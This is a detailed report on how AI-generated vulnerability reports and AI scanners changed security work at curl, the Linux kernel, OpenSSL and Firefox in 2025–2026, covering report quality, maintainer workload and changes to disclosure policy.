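curl transfers data between computers. People run it as a command, and programmers build its library, libcurl, into phones, cars, televisions and online services. Stenberg, who founded the project, estimates that there are about 30 billion copies in the world. Slides that Stenberg (2026) showed in May list seven people on the security team, himself included. No company owns curl, but some of the team work on it full time because businesses pay them for support.

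curl's policy is to publish every vulnerability report, including invalid ones, once the project has dealt with it. Stenberg also writes about the reports often and bluntly. Most of the figures therefore come from the people who handled the reports, but outsiders can check them against the published reports.

### Invented flaws and the end of the bounty

In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. They included a test and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But they attributed the flaw to a function that curl doesn't contain, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told a conference that he had wasted far too much time on the report (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

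curl was getting about two reports a week at the time. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, classed about 20% of the year's submissions as AI slop and put genuine vulnerabilities at about 5%. At that rate, the team came across a real vulnerability roughly once every ten weeks. Most of the other reports were wrong or described ordinary bugs without being obvious slop, and Stenberg thought people were sending more junk of their own as well.

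The end of the year was worse. In one week in December, curl's team received twelve reports through HackerOne, the platform that ran its bug bounty, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 20 December 2025 that he felt he had done nothing but handle reports that week. Some good reports also arrived, partly by email, and kept the team busy.

curl's bounty paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg believed the money attracted people who asked a chatbot for a flaw and sent off whatever it wrote. He added a question about AI use to the form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banning reporters achieved little because they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough, and on 1 February 2026 the project ended the bounty.

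During the same months, the team was fixing bugs that AI tools had found. Two security firms, ZeroPath and Aisle, had sent it lists totaling 809 possible issues. The team finished reviewing them in October 2025, and about 15%, or roughly 120, led to fixes, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 17 October. Stenberg was pleased with the result and wanted to keep working with both firms. A list of leads is probably easier to handle than a bounty report because the team can review it at its own pace, while a bounty report claims a vulnerability and its author is waiting for an answer and perhaps for money.

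### Accurate reports at twice the rate

At first, ending the bounty seemed to work. Late in February, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". The project had moved its reports to GitHub, but handling them privately there was awkward, so it returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards.

Reports then resumed at about double the 2025 rate, and most of them were good. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, at least as high as before the slop began. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs. Slop was no longer a problem, although nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

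Losing the bounty may have put off the worst reporters, but it can't explain why the other reports got so much better. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Those projects had not all recently cancelled a bounty, so better models are the likelier cause.

Better reports brought the curl team more work. By late May, it was receiving more than one report a day. If 15% of reports are vulnerabilities, seven reports a week include about one, ten times as many as in mid-2025. For each vulnerability, the team has to write a fix and an advisory and work out which version introduced the mistake. The other six reports also take time to assess. Assuming an average of four hours per report, which is at the low end of Stenberg's estimate of hours to days, seven reports take 28 hours a week.

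The reports also arrive unevenly. On 14 May 2026 the project received 18 within 24 hours. Two years earlier, it had taken two months to receive that many. At four hours each, 18 reports take 72 hours of work, nearly two weeks for one person. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 18 May that the team hurried through them because it did not know when another such day would come.

Many reports describe borderline cases between a bug and a vulnerability. In a letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that one Friday that month he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then retracted it after deciding it was just a bug. Duplicate reports are also more common because different people run the same tools on the same code.

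### The Mythos scan and the repairs that came before it

In May, Stenberg received a report from someone who had run Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

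The report also listed about twenty findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026) noted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that barely any of them were false positives. The model was good at noticing flaws in the code but much worse at judging whether they mattered for security.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, but he considered AI scanning in general far better at finding flaws than any older kind of analyser. Tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Those tools had the first chance to find the easy bugs, so the short list from Mythos reflects the state of curl's code at least as much as the model's ability.

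The team kept finding vulnerabilities at a record rate. The 24 June release fixed 18, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. One had been in the code since March 2001 and could let someone bypass authentication in programs that use libcurl, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 3 July 2026 that curl vulnerabilities are, on average, more than eight years old when found. Much of what the scanners report is therefore old mistakes, which may eventually run out.

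### A month without reports

After four months of this, the curl team took a break from vulnerability reports, accepting them only from customers with paid support contracts from 1 July to 3 August 2026. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) told everyone else that an emergency would have to wait until August. The project still welcomed ordinary bug reports and code contributions, and it delayed its next release by two weeks.

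curl is one of the organisations that may issue CVE numbers for their own software, and the rules require them to respond within 72 hours to some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg knew this and took the risk. Nobody needed a number in July, and he ignored the one report that reached his private email. Within days, the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed features that had been waiting, improved the documentation and returned to parts of the code that they had neglected since the flood began. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

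No company bought a support contract to keep access to the team during July. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users were not worried. They may instead not have known about the pause, or have assumed that the maintainers would help in an emergency anyway.

Stenberg did not yet know whether the pause had given attackers an advantage. It had not removed any flaws, and people who found some in July could keep their reports until August. But the next release, on 2 September, fixed only nine vulnerabilities in curl itself, along with 302 bugs. On 24 August, when three of the nine were pending, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's scanner showed an empty list.

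The next day Stenberg had 29 reports from Aisle. Six of them became CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort was writing for Aisle, which had a strong incentive to advertise the comparison, but Stenberg's own posts support the basic sequence of events. An empty list evidently shows only that one tool, used in one way, no longer finds anything new. The release after that came just six weeks later, on 14 October, and fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

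### A serious flaw found by AI

One of those 22 was CVE-2026-92392, among the worst flaws found in curl in years. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, the company's free scanning service, and reported it on 15 September. Like the flaw in FFmpeg's SMUSH decoder, it is a use-after-free. In the worst case, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone who uploads a file to it.

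The flaw is hard to exploit. The victim has to upload something of roughly the right size to the attacker's server over HTTP/2, the predecessor of HTTP/3. The attacker also has to know how the victim's copy of curl arranges its memory, which varies between versions of Linux and the programs that use the library. Most attempts would probably just crash curl. The team therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical, but it was still the first high-severity vulnerability in curl since October 2023.

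Tong had supplied a complete setup for reproducing the flaw, and the team confirmed it within hours. The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and released the fix 29 days after the report. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026) explained that the team was keeping the details secret until the fix was out.

The report did not have to wait behind trivial ones, because curl's team could tell quickly that it was serious. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were easy to recognise as less than high severity. The team spends hours and days on finer distinctions, above all between a low-severity vulnerability and an ordinary bug. It can therefore put serious reports first without fully assessing all the others. But because of the July pause, even a serious report sent on 1 July would have waited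 a month unless it came from a paying customer.

The Mythos report in May stated that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-92392 is a memory-safety vulnerability, so the scan missed it unless the mistake entered the code later.

Aisle said on release day that 18 of the published CVEs came from a single audit of curl. Over about a year, its staff and tools had found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group in the project's history. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reported "nothing but positive experiences". Aisle also sends many findings, but skilled people at the company check them, and its employees have written several dozen changes to curl's code. This is part of the work that strangers with AI tools usually leave to the maintainers.

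### Why curl cannot ignore minor vulnerabilities

Within a week of that release, Stenberg described curl's main maintainers as overloaded and "brought to the brink". They had discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE system made this impractical because a reporter who is refused a CVE number can appeal. If the flaw is a real vulnerability, someone else will issue the number, so curl would have saved little by refusing and would have lost control of the public entry.

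The curl project can refuse to assign a CVE number to something that is not a vulnerability, although settling the matter may take months. In December 2025 someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that begins with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so in most cases an attacker would first need access to the victim's machine. curl fixed the bug on 8 December and decided that it did not deserve a CVE. The reporter took the case to MITRE, which asked for curl's reasons in February, May and June. Each time Stenberg sent much the same answer. MITRE agreed with him on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

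Stenberg also objects to such entries because they take up other people's time. Every CVE for curl makes security teams around the world find and update the copies they run. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, calls this a huge burden that the curl project itself doesn't bear, and argues that the project should not impose it for theoretical problems. Without a CVE, however, a few users with very odd setups may get no warning. Stenberg concedes that the team doesn't know how people use curl and that those affected might rate a flaw differently.

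Other people have told Stenberg to ignore all reports that involve AI because they object to AI itself. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that the reports are typically accurate, though much too long, and that leaving a real vulnerability in place because of who or what found it would betray curl's users. The project's reputation and the support contracts that pay some of the maintainers also depend on fixing such flaws.

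The team instead requires more before it calls something a vulnerability. Its policy describes a low-severity flaw as one that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger", and lists problems that don't count as vulnerabilities. The list includes small memory leaks and problems that arise only when a programmer uses the library against its documentation. A flaw that lets a malicious server crash curl, but do nothing worse, usually doesn't count either. By that standard, the Minithumb crash would probably be an ordinary bug, although it scores 3.3 under CVSS. The team doesn't use CVSS, which it considers broken.

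A stricter threshold makes particular sense for reports from AI tools. libcurl's options can be combined in an almost unlimited number of ways, and these tools can try combinations that no reasonable user would choose. Some will produce behaviour that the documentation doesn't predict, and a tool or its operator can report each one as a vulnerability.

### Minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public issue tracker. High- and critical-severity ones stay private on HackerOne until a fix is ready, and anyone unsure of the severity can report there first. Other projects, including the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, have made similar changes.

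Stenberg admits that a public report takes just as much work as a private one, but he hopes more people will share that work. Outsiders can comment on whether a flaw is a vulnerability, propose a fix or help with the advisory. He had also noticed that, after each release, researchers fed the new fixes to AI models and looked for related mistakes or gaps. If the work is public, they can do this before the release, when the team can still correct the fix. Distributors of curl can also prepare earlier.

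Attackers can read the same pages and may have time to exploit a flaw described there before it is fixed. Most users then get the fix only with the next release, and releases normally come eight weeks apart. Stenberg calls the extra time for attackers "unfortunate" and sees no way to avoid it.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because curl already added fixes for lesser flaws to its public code as soon as they were ready, and attackers could study them there. Attackers now also get the explanation, and they get it earlier. But several people with similar tools often find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users less than it used to.

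The rule also relies on correct ratings, since a serious flaw posted as a minor one would be visible to everyone. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found. Language models likewise tended to overrate reports in tests by Feng, Li and Zhang. The ratings also don't account for attackers who combine several minor flaws, because curl rates each flaw by itself.

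Unlike libxml2 under Wellnhofer, curl gives up secrecy only where a mistake would be least costly, and still keeps it for flaws like CVE-2026-92392.

### Forty-five findings in one email

At the end of October, one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. On 5 November, the project received an automated email titled "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner rated one vulnerability medium and 44 low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had still not examined two weeks later. Stenberg filed the 45 vulnerabilities as public issues over several days to ease the load on his colleagues.

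The team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium. It classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The last was the wrong way round, since it recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's success rate depends on the question:

| What counts as right | Findings | Share of the 45 |
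|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability with the severity the scanner gave it | 4 | 9% |
| A vulnerability of any severity | 5 | 11% |
| A vulnerability or an ordinary bug | 41 | 91% |

The 91% figure is useful to a programmer deciding whether a finding is worth reading, and the 11% figure to someone deciding whether to drop other work for a security problem. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) accepts both figures. He praises the reports' quality but calls them "way too eager" to claim a vulnerability.

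Earlier in the year, about 43% of the reports curl received described ordinary bugs, and in the spring 15 to 16% described vulnerabilities. Together, that makes a little under 60% that described real flaws, so the scanner's 91% is a clear improvement.

Its 11% may be lower than the spring's 16% because the team had raised the threshold for "low" in the meantime. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities before, and adding just two of them would bring the total to seven out of 45, or 16%. The stricter threshold affects the 91% much less, because it moves findings from "vulnerability" to "bug", and both count as real.

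Thirteen days after the email, the curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems it had to fix. The scanner had supplied patches for several of them, and a few patches were almost exactly right. More often, someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Even so, the few nearly correct patches are some progress since February, when Stenberg said that patches from AI tools were never good.

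He also doubted that many of the fixes would matter to anyone. Unlike bugs that users report, those a scanner finds may never have affected anyone. He wrote that curl may have to reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

If curl left, it would lose the scanner that found the serious flaw in September. A filter could be a better option. If the service had sent only findings that it rated medium or higher, the team would have received one report in November, of a real vulnerability. But the service would also have withheld four low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 bugs. Stenberg thought that others would probably have found and reported these flaws separately. In that case, a filter at Anthropic would postpone part of the work, and the later reports would come from people who may know less about the flaws.

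### Better code and exhausted maintainers

People on opposite sides of the dispute tend to quote only one of Stenberg's two views. In May he wrote that every reported problem means a fixed issue and a better curl. In October he wrote, "We can't continue down this spiraling path with our sanity intact." Both can be true because a fix in curl eventually reaches billions of devices, while only a handful of maintainers have to assess the report and make the change.

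There is strong evidence that the reports improve curl. The project has fixed hundreds of mistakes, some of which had survived decades of human review and years of fuzzing, and one flaw that could have let an attacker take over a computer. Most recent findings are much less serious than that flaw, and Stenberg expects new ones to be even less serious.

Most of the evidence of strain comes from the maintainers' own accounts. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week before the surge in reports. In May he said that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The team also merged fewer new features than it wanted into the June release. But that release contained 276 bug fixes and the next one 302, so the security reports had not stopped ordinary repairs, and the team attended to the one high-severity report within hours. Up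 to November 2026, overload had taken up the maintainers' free time and left users with fewer new features, but there was no sign that it had delayed a serious repair.

curl depends on very few people. Four authors have written 70% of the changes in its history, and new volunteers could not quickly replace their knowledge of the code. libxml2's maintainer left after years of unpaid security work. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but in May he did not expect them to.

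## The Linux kernel and OpenSSL: treating minor flaws as ordinary bugs

curl's team can spend days deciding whether a report describes a low-severity vulnerability or an ordinary bug. The developers of the Linux kernel mostly skip that question and repair both in the same way. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among programs, on most web servers and every Android phone. Greg Kroah-Hartman manages its stable releases, the versions that receive only repairs. His slides for a 2026 talk, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, put the previous year's work at 78,209 changes by 5,221 developers, or about nine changes an hour.

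Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and still leads its development, has long held the same view of security. In *Linux 2.6.25.10*, Torvalds (2008) called security bugs "just 'normal bugs'" and said he disliked embargoes, the periods of secrecy before a fix. He wanted to fix a flaw at once and saw no point in announcing it afterward. The same day, he added that boring bugs matter far more than spectacular security holes because there are so many more of them.

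### A CVE for any fix that might matter

The kernel project has issued its own CVE numbers since February 2024. Three people review the fixes that enter the stable releases, and a fix gets a number if at least two of them vote for it. Kroah-Hartman reads the patches in an email program, another member checks the answers of language models, and the third combines text searches with manual review (Kroah-Hartman, 2026, *Linux CVE assignment process*).

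According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, though often nobody notices this when fixing it. The team that assigns CVE numbers is therefore "overly cautious", but it doesn't give every bug a number. In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, Jones (2024), one of the three reviewers, counted 863 CVEs among 16,514 changes in the first months, about 5%. He gives a broken LED driver as an example of a bug that would not get one.

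When the Linux kernel detects a problem, it often logs a warning and keeps running. But owners can set a machine to stop at any warning, and Kroah-Hartman says that a few billion embedded devices and many cloud servers use that setting. Anyone who can trigger a warning can shut those machines down, so the fix for a bug that allows this gets a CVE. A bug that destroys a user's files does not get one, because Kroah-Hartman reads the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as excluding data loss, although he would prefer to include it.

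The team also refuses to rate severity. A flaw in a driver that lets a computer act as a USB device may be serious on a phone but irrelevant on a server in a locked room, and the team doesn't know which a user has. Jones says that attackers might use even a harmless-looking flaw as one step in a longer attack. Kroah-Hartman tells users to ignore the CVSS scores that the US government's database adds.

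A count of kernel CVEs is therefore a poor measure of danger. It mixes flaws that let an attacker take over a machine with flaws that trigger a log warning. It also counts fixes, because the team normally assigns a CVE number one to two weeks after the fix appears in a release, so a project that fixed nothing would have a count of zero.

The number of CVEs published in a given period even depends on the reviewers' schedules. The kernel project published 432 CVEs between the morning of 19 July 2026 and the following afternoon, according to a message that Wheeler (2026) quotes in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*. In the same discussion, Kroah-Hartman explained that six weeks of conferences and holidays had left him far behind on reviews, and he had spent part of the weekend reducing the backlog.

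### Counts per release

A new kernel version comes out every eight or nine weeks. Before a conference in September 2026, Kroah-Hartman posted a graph of CVEs per version, and journalists read slightly different numbers off it:

| Kernel version | TechSpot | Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 to 6.19 | About 500 each | About 500 each |
| 7.0 | About 1,000 | About 1,200 |
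| 7.2 | Over 1,500 | Nearly 2,000 |

The older figure fits Kroah-Hartman's statement in February that the team issued about 60 CVEs a week, or roughly 500 per version. Both outlets attribute the rise to AI tools. Under the graph, someone asked whether the new versions were full of new bugs. Kroah-Hartman replied that some tools had apparently become better at finding bugs in recent months, and that most of the flaws with CVE numbers originated in version 5.15, from 2021.

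Most of the added flaws are probably minor. Phoronix, a Linux news site quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, describes them as mostly lower-priority and often in old or obscure drivers. Of the 203 vulnerabilities that one Linux distributor fixed in a single June update, Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for the Linux Kernel* (2026) rates 80% as low, 18% as medium and 2%, or about four, as high. Kroah-Hartman rejects general ratings of this kind, and many of the 203 may predate the AI tools.

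### What the missing ratings cost users

Users have to do the sorting that the kernel team declines to do. Each kernel CVE lists the source files it affects, so a company can automatically discard CVEs for parts of the kernel it doesn't use. Kroah-Hartman estimated in July that about 10% remain on a normal system, which would be 43 of the 432. At version 7.2's rate of about 170 to 250 CVEs a week, a company would have 17 to 25 left to read. In February he had put the number at ten and called reading them "trivial".

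Kroah-Hartman would rather have users install every stable release than choose among fixes. The developers test the fixes together, so anyone who picks individual ones ends up with a kernel that nobody else has tested. Some cloud companies once jointly scored kernel CVEs for their own kind of use, but he says they apparently all stopped because updating regularly was simpler.

Jan Schaumann, who started the July discussion, also considered it hopeless to rank individual kernel changes, according to a passage quoted in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026). But he had not seen large organisations manage to run the latest kernel everywhere. In his experience, most update when one flaw gets enough attention that somebody bothers them about it. Kroah-Hartman countered that Android keeps billions of devices up to date with one very overworked developer in charge. Android is a single product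 with a large company behind it, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital with hundreds of different systems could do the same.

### Five to ten reports a day on the private list

The kernel has a private mailing list for security reports, where a small group of officers checks each one and passes it to the maintainers of the affected code. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman estimated that the list got about one report a week of a flaw that an AI had invented, which he thought wasn't bad compared with other projects.

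Willy Tarreau, who works on the list, described the growth in reports in a comment that Willison (2026) republished on 3 April. Two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, and Tarreau blamed AI slop for the whole increase. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Kroah-Hartman told Vaughan-Nichols (2026) that he had seen the same jump in quality but could not explain it.

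Reports also began to duplicate each other. Tarreau wrote in the April comment that two people finding the same bug with similar tools had never happened before and now happened daily. Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" on 17 May in his announcement of a test version of Linux 7.1 (reproduced in GamingOnLinux, 2026). He wrote that the officers spent all their time forwarding reports or telling people that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier. Reporters could not see the earlier reports because the list was private.

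Duplicate reports therefore wasted time even when they accurately described real bugs. If three people report the same bug, the officers have to read all three reports closely enough to recognise that they match, but the reports lead to only one fix.

### Is a bug that AI found still a secret?

As a remedy, Torvalds had proposed on 6 May to stop handling bugs found with more or less standard AI tools on a private list. If one person can find a bug with such tools, he argued, others can too, and "that bug pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET". He saw secrecy as the only reason to have a private list. If a bug is not secret, in his view, handling it privately only keeps away people who could help fix it.

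Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, thought this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools himself and knew that skill and luck affect the results, so a reporter who had guided the tool carefully might have found something nobody else would. But most reporters believed they had done something exceptional, and the list had just received up to three reports of the same issue within two days. On 8 May, Tarreau estimated that there had been about one duplicate a day over the previous week. He had also asked a model on his own computer to search all of the kernel's networking code for one class of bug, and it found a recently published bug without any hint.

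If the list was still getting five to ten reports a day, one duplicate a day means that 10 to 20% of reports repeated an earlier one. That is far above the older estimate of 5.7% a year for rediscovery of secretly held vulnerabilities. Even at that rate, most of the bugs had only one known finder. Others, including attackers, may have found them without reporting them, but the duplicates alone do not support a claim about every bug that AI finds.

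Kroah-Hartman agreed with Torvalds and gave another reason. He said that anything an online model finds is already public, because AI companies feed their models' output back into training, or outside companies at least monitor it. This argument is weaker than the one from duplicates, because he offered no evidence for it and it would not apply to a model on the finder's own computer.

Joshua Peisach objected on the same mailing list. Anyone can search open-source code for bugs, with or without AI, but few people know about a particular bug until somebody announces it. In *Documentation*, Peisach (2026) compared such a bug to a needle in a haystack and feared that publishing it would point attackers to it before a fix existed. His example was Dirty Frag, a flaw that became public with its own website but no patch or CVE.

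Tarreau replied that criminals had probably been using such bugs already, perhaps for weeks or months. He wanted reporters to withhold the code that triggers a bug, which would slow unskilled attackers, who he thought did the most damage. This protects users only partly, since a skilled attacker may be able to write that code from the description. Peisach also asked whether the rule could be temporary, because a program contains a finite number of bugs. Tarreau answered that the team regularly updates its rules as circumstances change.

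### The rule the kernel adopted

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says that anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". They should mention that they have a reproducer but share it only privately, and only if a maintainer asks. The private list is now for urgent bugs that attackers can easily exploit on correctly configured systems and that threaten many users. An older version of the page already allowed public reports of flaws that widely available scanners could find, so the change extends an existing exception.

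The page also asks for a short plain-text report, a tested reproducer and, if possible, a tested patch. AI tools seem to read these instructions, and Tarreau noticed that reports mostly followed them. The page discourages reports about code with a single maintainer and no changes in over a year, on the theory that hardly anyone uses it. Discouraging such reports will usually be right for drivers for hardware that is no longer in use, but FFmpeg's SMUSH decoder was exposed to attack even though few people used the format.

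Read literally, the rule makes even serious AI-found flaws public, but the same page tells people who are unsure whether a bug belongs on the private list to report it there. curl, by contrast, publishes only reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, whatever tool found them. A finder who wants the kernel team to keep a flaw private could leave out any mention of AI, as some of curl's bounty hunters did when a form asked about it.

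Making reports public doesn't reduce the number of real bugs to fix. According to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Kroah-Hartman called the recent flaws "very minor" in May and had seen no real increase in fixes. By July he expected at least 18 months of work "to dig ourselves out of this mess". The security team has since obtained funding for a full-time developer, according to his slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process*. The networking developers receive the most AI reports and still have to deal with them in public.

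*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists three other projects that have reached similar conclusions. They are BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, whose software runs the internet's naming system.

### Twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL

OpenSSL's developers rate each vulnerability by severity and handle it accordingly. Under their security policy, low-severity flaws include those that affect only the command-line tool or unlikely configurations. The developers fix these in the public development code straight away and need not issue a new release. They keep moderate flaws private until the next planned release, which can include fixes for several of them. They also keep high-severity flaws private, but issue new releases of all supported versions to fix them, within a month if possible.

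On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities and credited Aisle, the security firm that also audited curl, with finding all of them. OpenSSL rated ten as low severity, one as moderate and one as high. In the high-severity flaw, the code that reads encrypted messages in a format used for secure email copied a value from the message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fitted. An attacker without a valid key could send a message with an oversized value and crash the program, or possibly run their own code.

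The moderate flaw could also corrupt memory, but only when a program opened a damaged file of a type that normally holds the user's own keys, and programs seldom accept such files from strangers.

One of the ten low-severity flaws sounds worse than its rating. With certain signature methods, OpenSSL's command-line tool could sign only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and report success. An attacker could then change the rest of the file, and the tool would still accept the signature. Programs that check the whole file through the library would reject it, so the flaw endangered only people who both signed and checked large files with that tool.

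That mistake was less than a year old. Aisle dates three of the others to between 1998 and 2000, and says one came from SSLeay, OpenSSL's predecessor. Specialists had audited and fuzzed this code for years. Aisle also says its AI system proposed the patches that OpenSSL accepted for five of the twelve. OpenSSL's developers wrote most of the other patches.

### What each project saves and gives up

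The ten minor flaws alone would not have required a release, so the many companies that build OpenSSL into their products would not have had to test and ship an urgent update. The drawback, as at curl, is that attackers can read a fix before most users get it. In January the high-severity flaw required a release anyway, so users received all twelve fixes in one update.

OpenSSL's ratings also weaken the kernel team's claim that nobody can judge severity without knowing how people use the software. OpenSSL runs in many kinds of products too, and its developers rate flaws by asking how programs commonly use the affected code. The rating will be wrong for some users with unusual setups, but the others learn which of the twelve flaws needs attention first. The kernel has many more possible configurations, so its ratings would be wrong more often.

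Volume is the more practical obstacle. If rating a flaw took an hour, the 1,500 or more CVEs in Linux 7.2 would occupy at least four people full time from one release to the next. The CVE team has three core members, who also have other duties. The kernel's developers avoid that work, but every organisation that cannot install each new release has to do some of it itself.

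## Firefox: a staffed team that repaired hundreds of flaws in a month

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI models found about four in five of them, according to figures in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Firefox offers the strongest support of any project for the view that AI finds flaws people never had time to look for.

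### The first scan

Anthropic originally chose Firefox to test its models. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in a benchmark on reproducing known vulnerabilities, so the company wanted a harder test. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced many old Firefox vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen these in its training data, Anthropic told it to look for unknown ones in the current version.

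After 20 minutes the model found a use-after-free flaw in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Three researchers checked the flaw and reported it to Mozilla with a description and a draft patch. By then the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. A Mozilla researcher encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each crash first, even if it was unclear whether it mattered for security.

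Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 were ordinary bugs, some of a kind that fuzzers also find.

About 20% of the reports therefore described vulnerabilities, not much more than curl's 15 to 16% that spring, but Mozilla was pleased with them. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* credits the small test cases, which let its security team reproduce each problem quickly, and says that engineers began adding fixes within hours. Mozilla also had the staff to respond. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) quotes Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that Mozilla mobilised "as sort of an incident response", with several engineering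 teams. Firefox 148, released on 24 February, included fixes for all 22 vulnerabilities.

### Where the 423 bugs came from

Anthropic then gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, Mythos found 271 that were fixed in Firefox 150. People outside Mozilla reported 41. The other 111 were found internally and split roughly equally among Mythos findings fixed in other releases, findings by other AI models, and findings by older methods such as fuzzing. The older methods therefore found about 37 bugs, fewer than a tenth of the total.

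Mozilla published a small sample of these flaws, including a 20-year-old use-after-free in code that transforms XML documents and a 15-year-old bug in the element that labels a group of form fields. Another flaw involved table cells. A web page can make a cell extend to the bottom of its table, and Firefox stored the number of rows the cell covered in a space that holds values only up to 65,535. A table with more rows than that overflowed the space. A tiny page can trigger this bug, but fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

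Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the team had seen. Such researchers reason through the source code to find bugs that fuzzers miss, but the work is slow and few people can do it. If Holley is right, the Firefox bugs survived mainly because too few skilled people had time to read the code.

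In earlier years, researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's protections by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla changed the design instead of repairing each case, so that nobody could alter the templates in the browser's most privileged process. According to Mozilla's logs, the model tried this route many times and failed, so this one change had saved the team an unknown number of separate repairs.

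### Why the press thought most of them were minor

SecurityWeek's early report *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the advisory for Firefox 150 listed just over 40 CVEs and credited only three to Claude. It inferred that many of the 271 bugs were "likely lower-severity issues" or did not qualify for a public CVE.

The inference was reasonable, but Mozilla gave each flaw reported by outsiders its own CVE and grouped everything its staff had found into a few large entries. In Firefox 150, three grouped entries covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. The three CVEs credited to Claude were for bugs that Anthropic had sent earlier, which were not among the 271.

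Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla published the ratings:

| Rating | What it means at Mozilla | Share of the 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Like high, but already public or known to be in use by attackers | 0 |
| High | Normal behaviour, such as opening a web page, can trigger the flaw | 180 (66%) |
| Moderate | Would be high, but the victim has to do something unusual and complex | 80 (30%) |
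| Low | Annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash | 11 (4%) |

### What a high rating means

Mozilla's engineers rate a flaw high if a testing tool reports certain memory errors, such as a use-after-free or access beyond the end of a buffer. They assume that an attacker could exploit any of these with enough effort. They generally don't try to build a working attack, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has built one.

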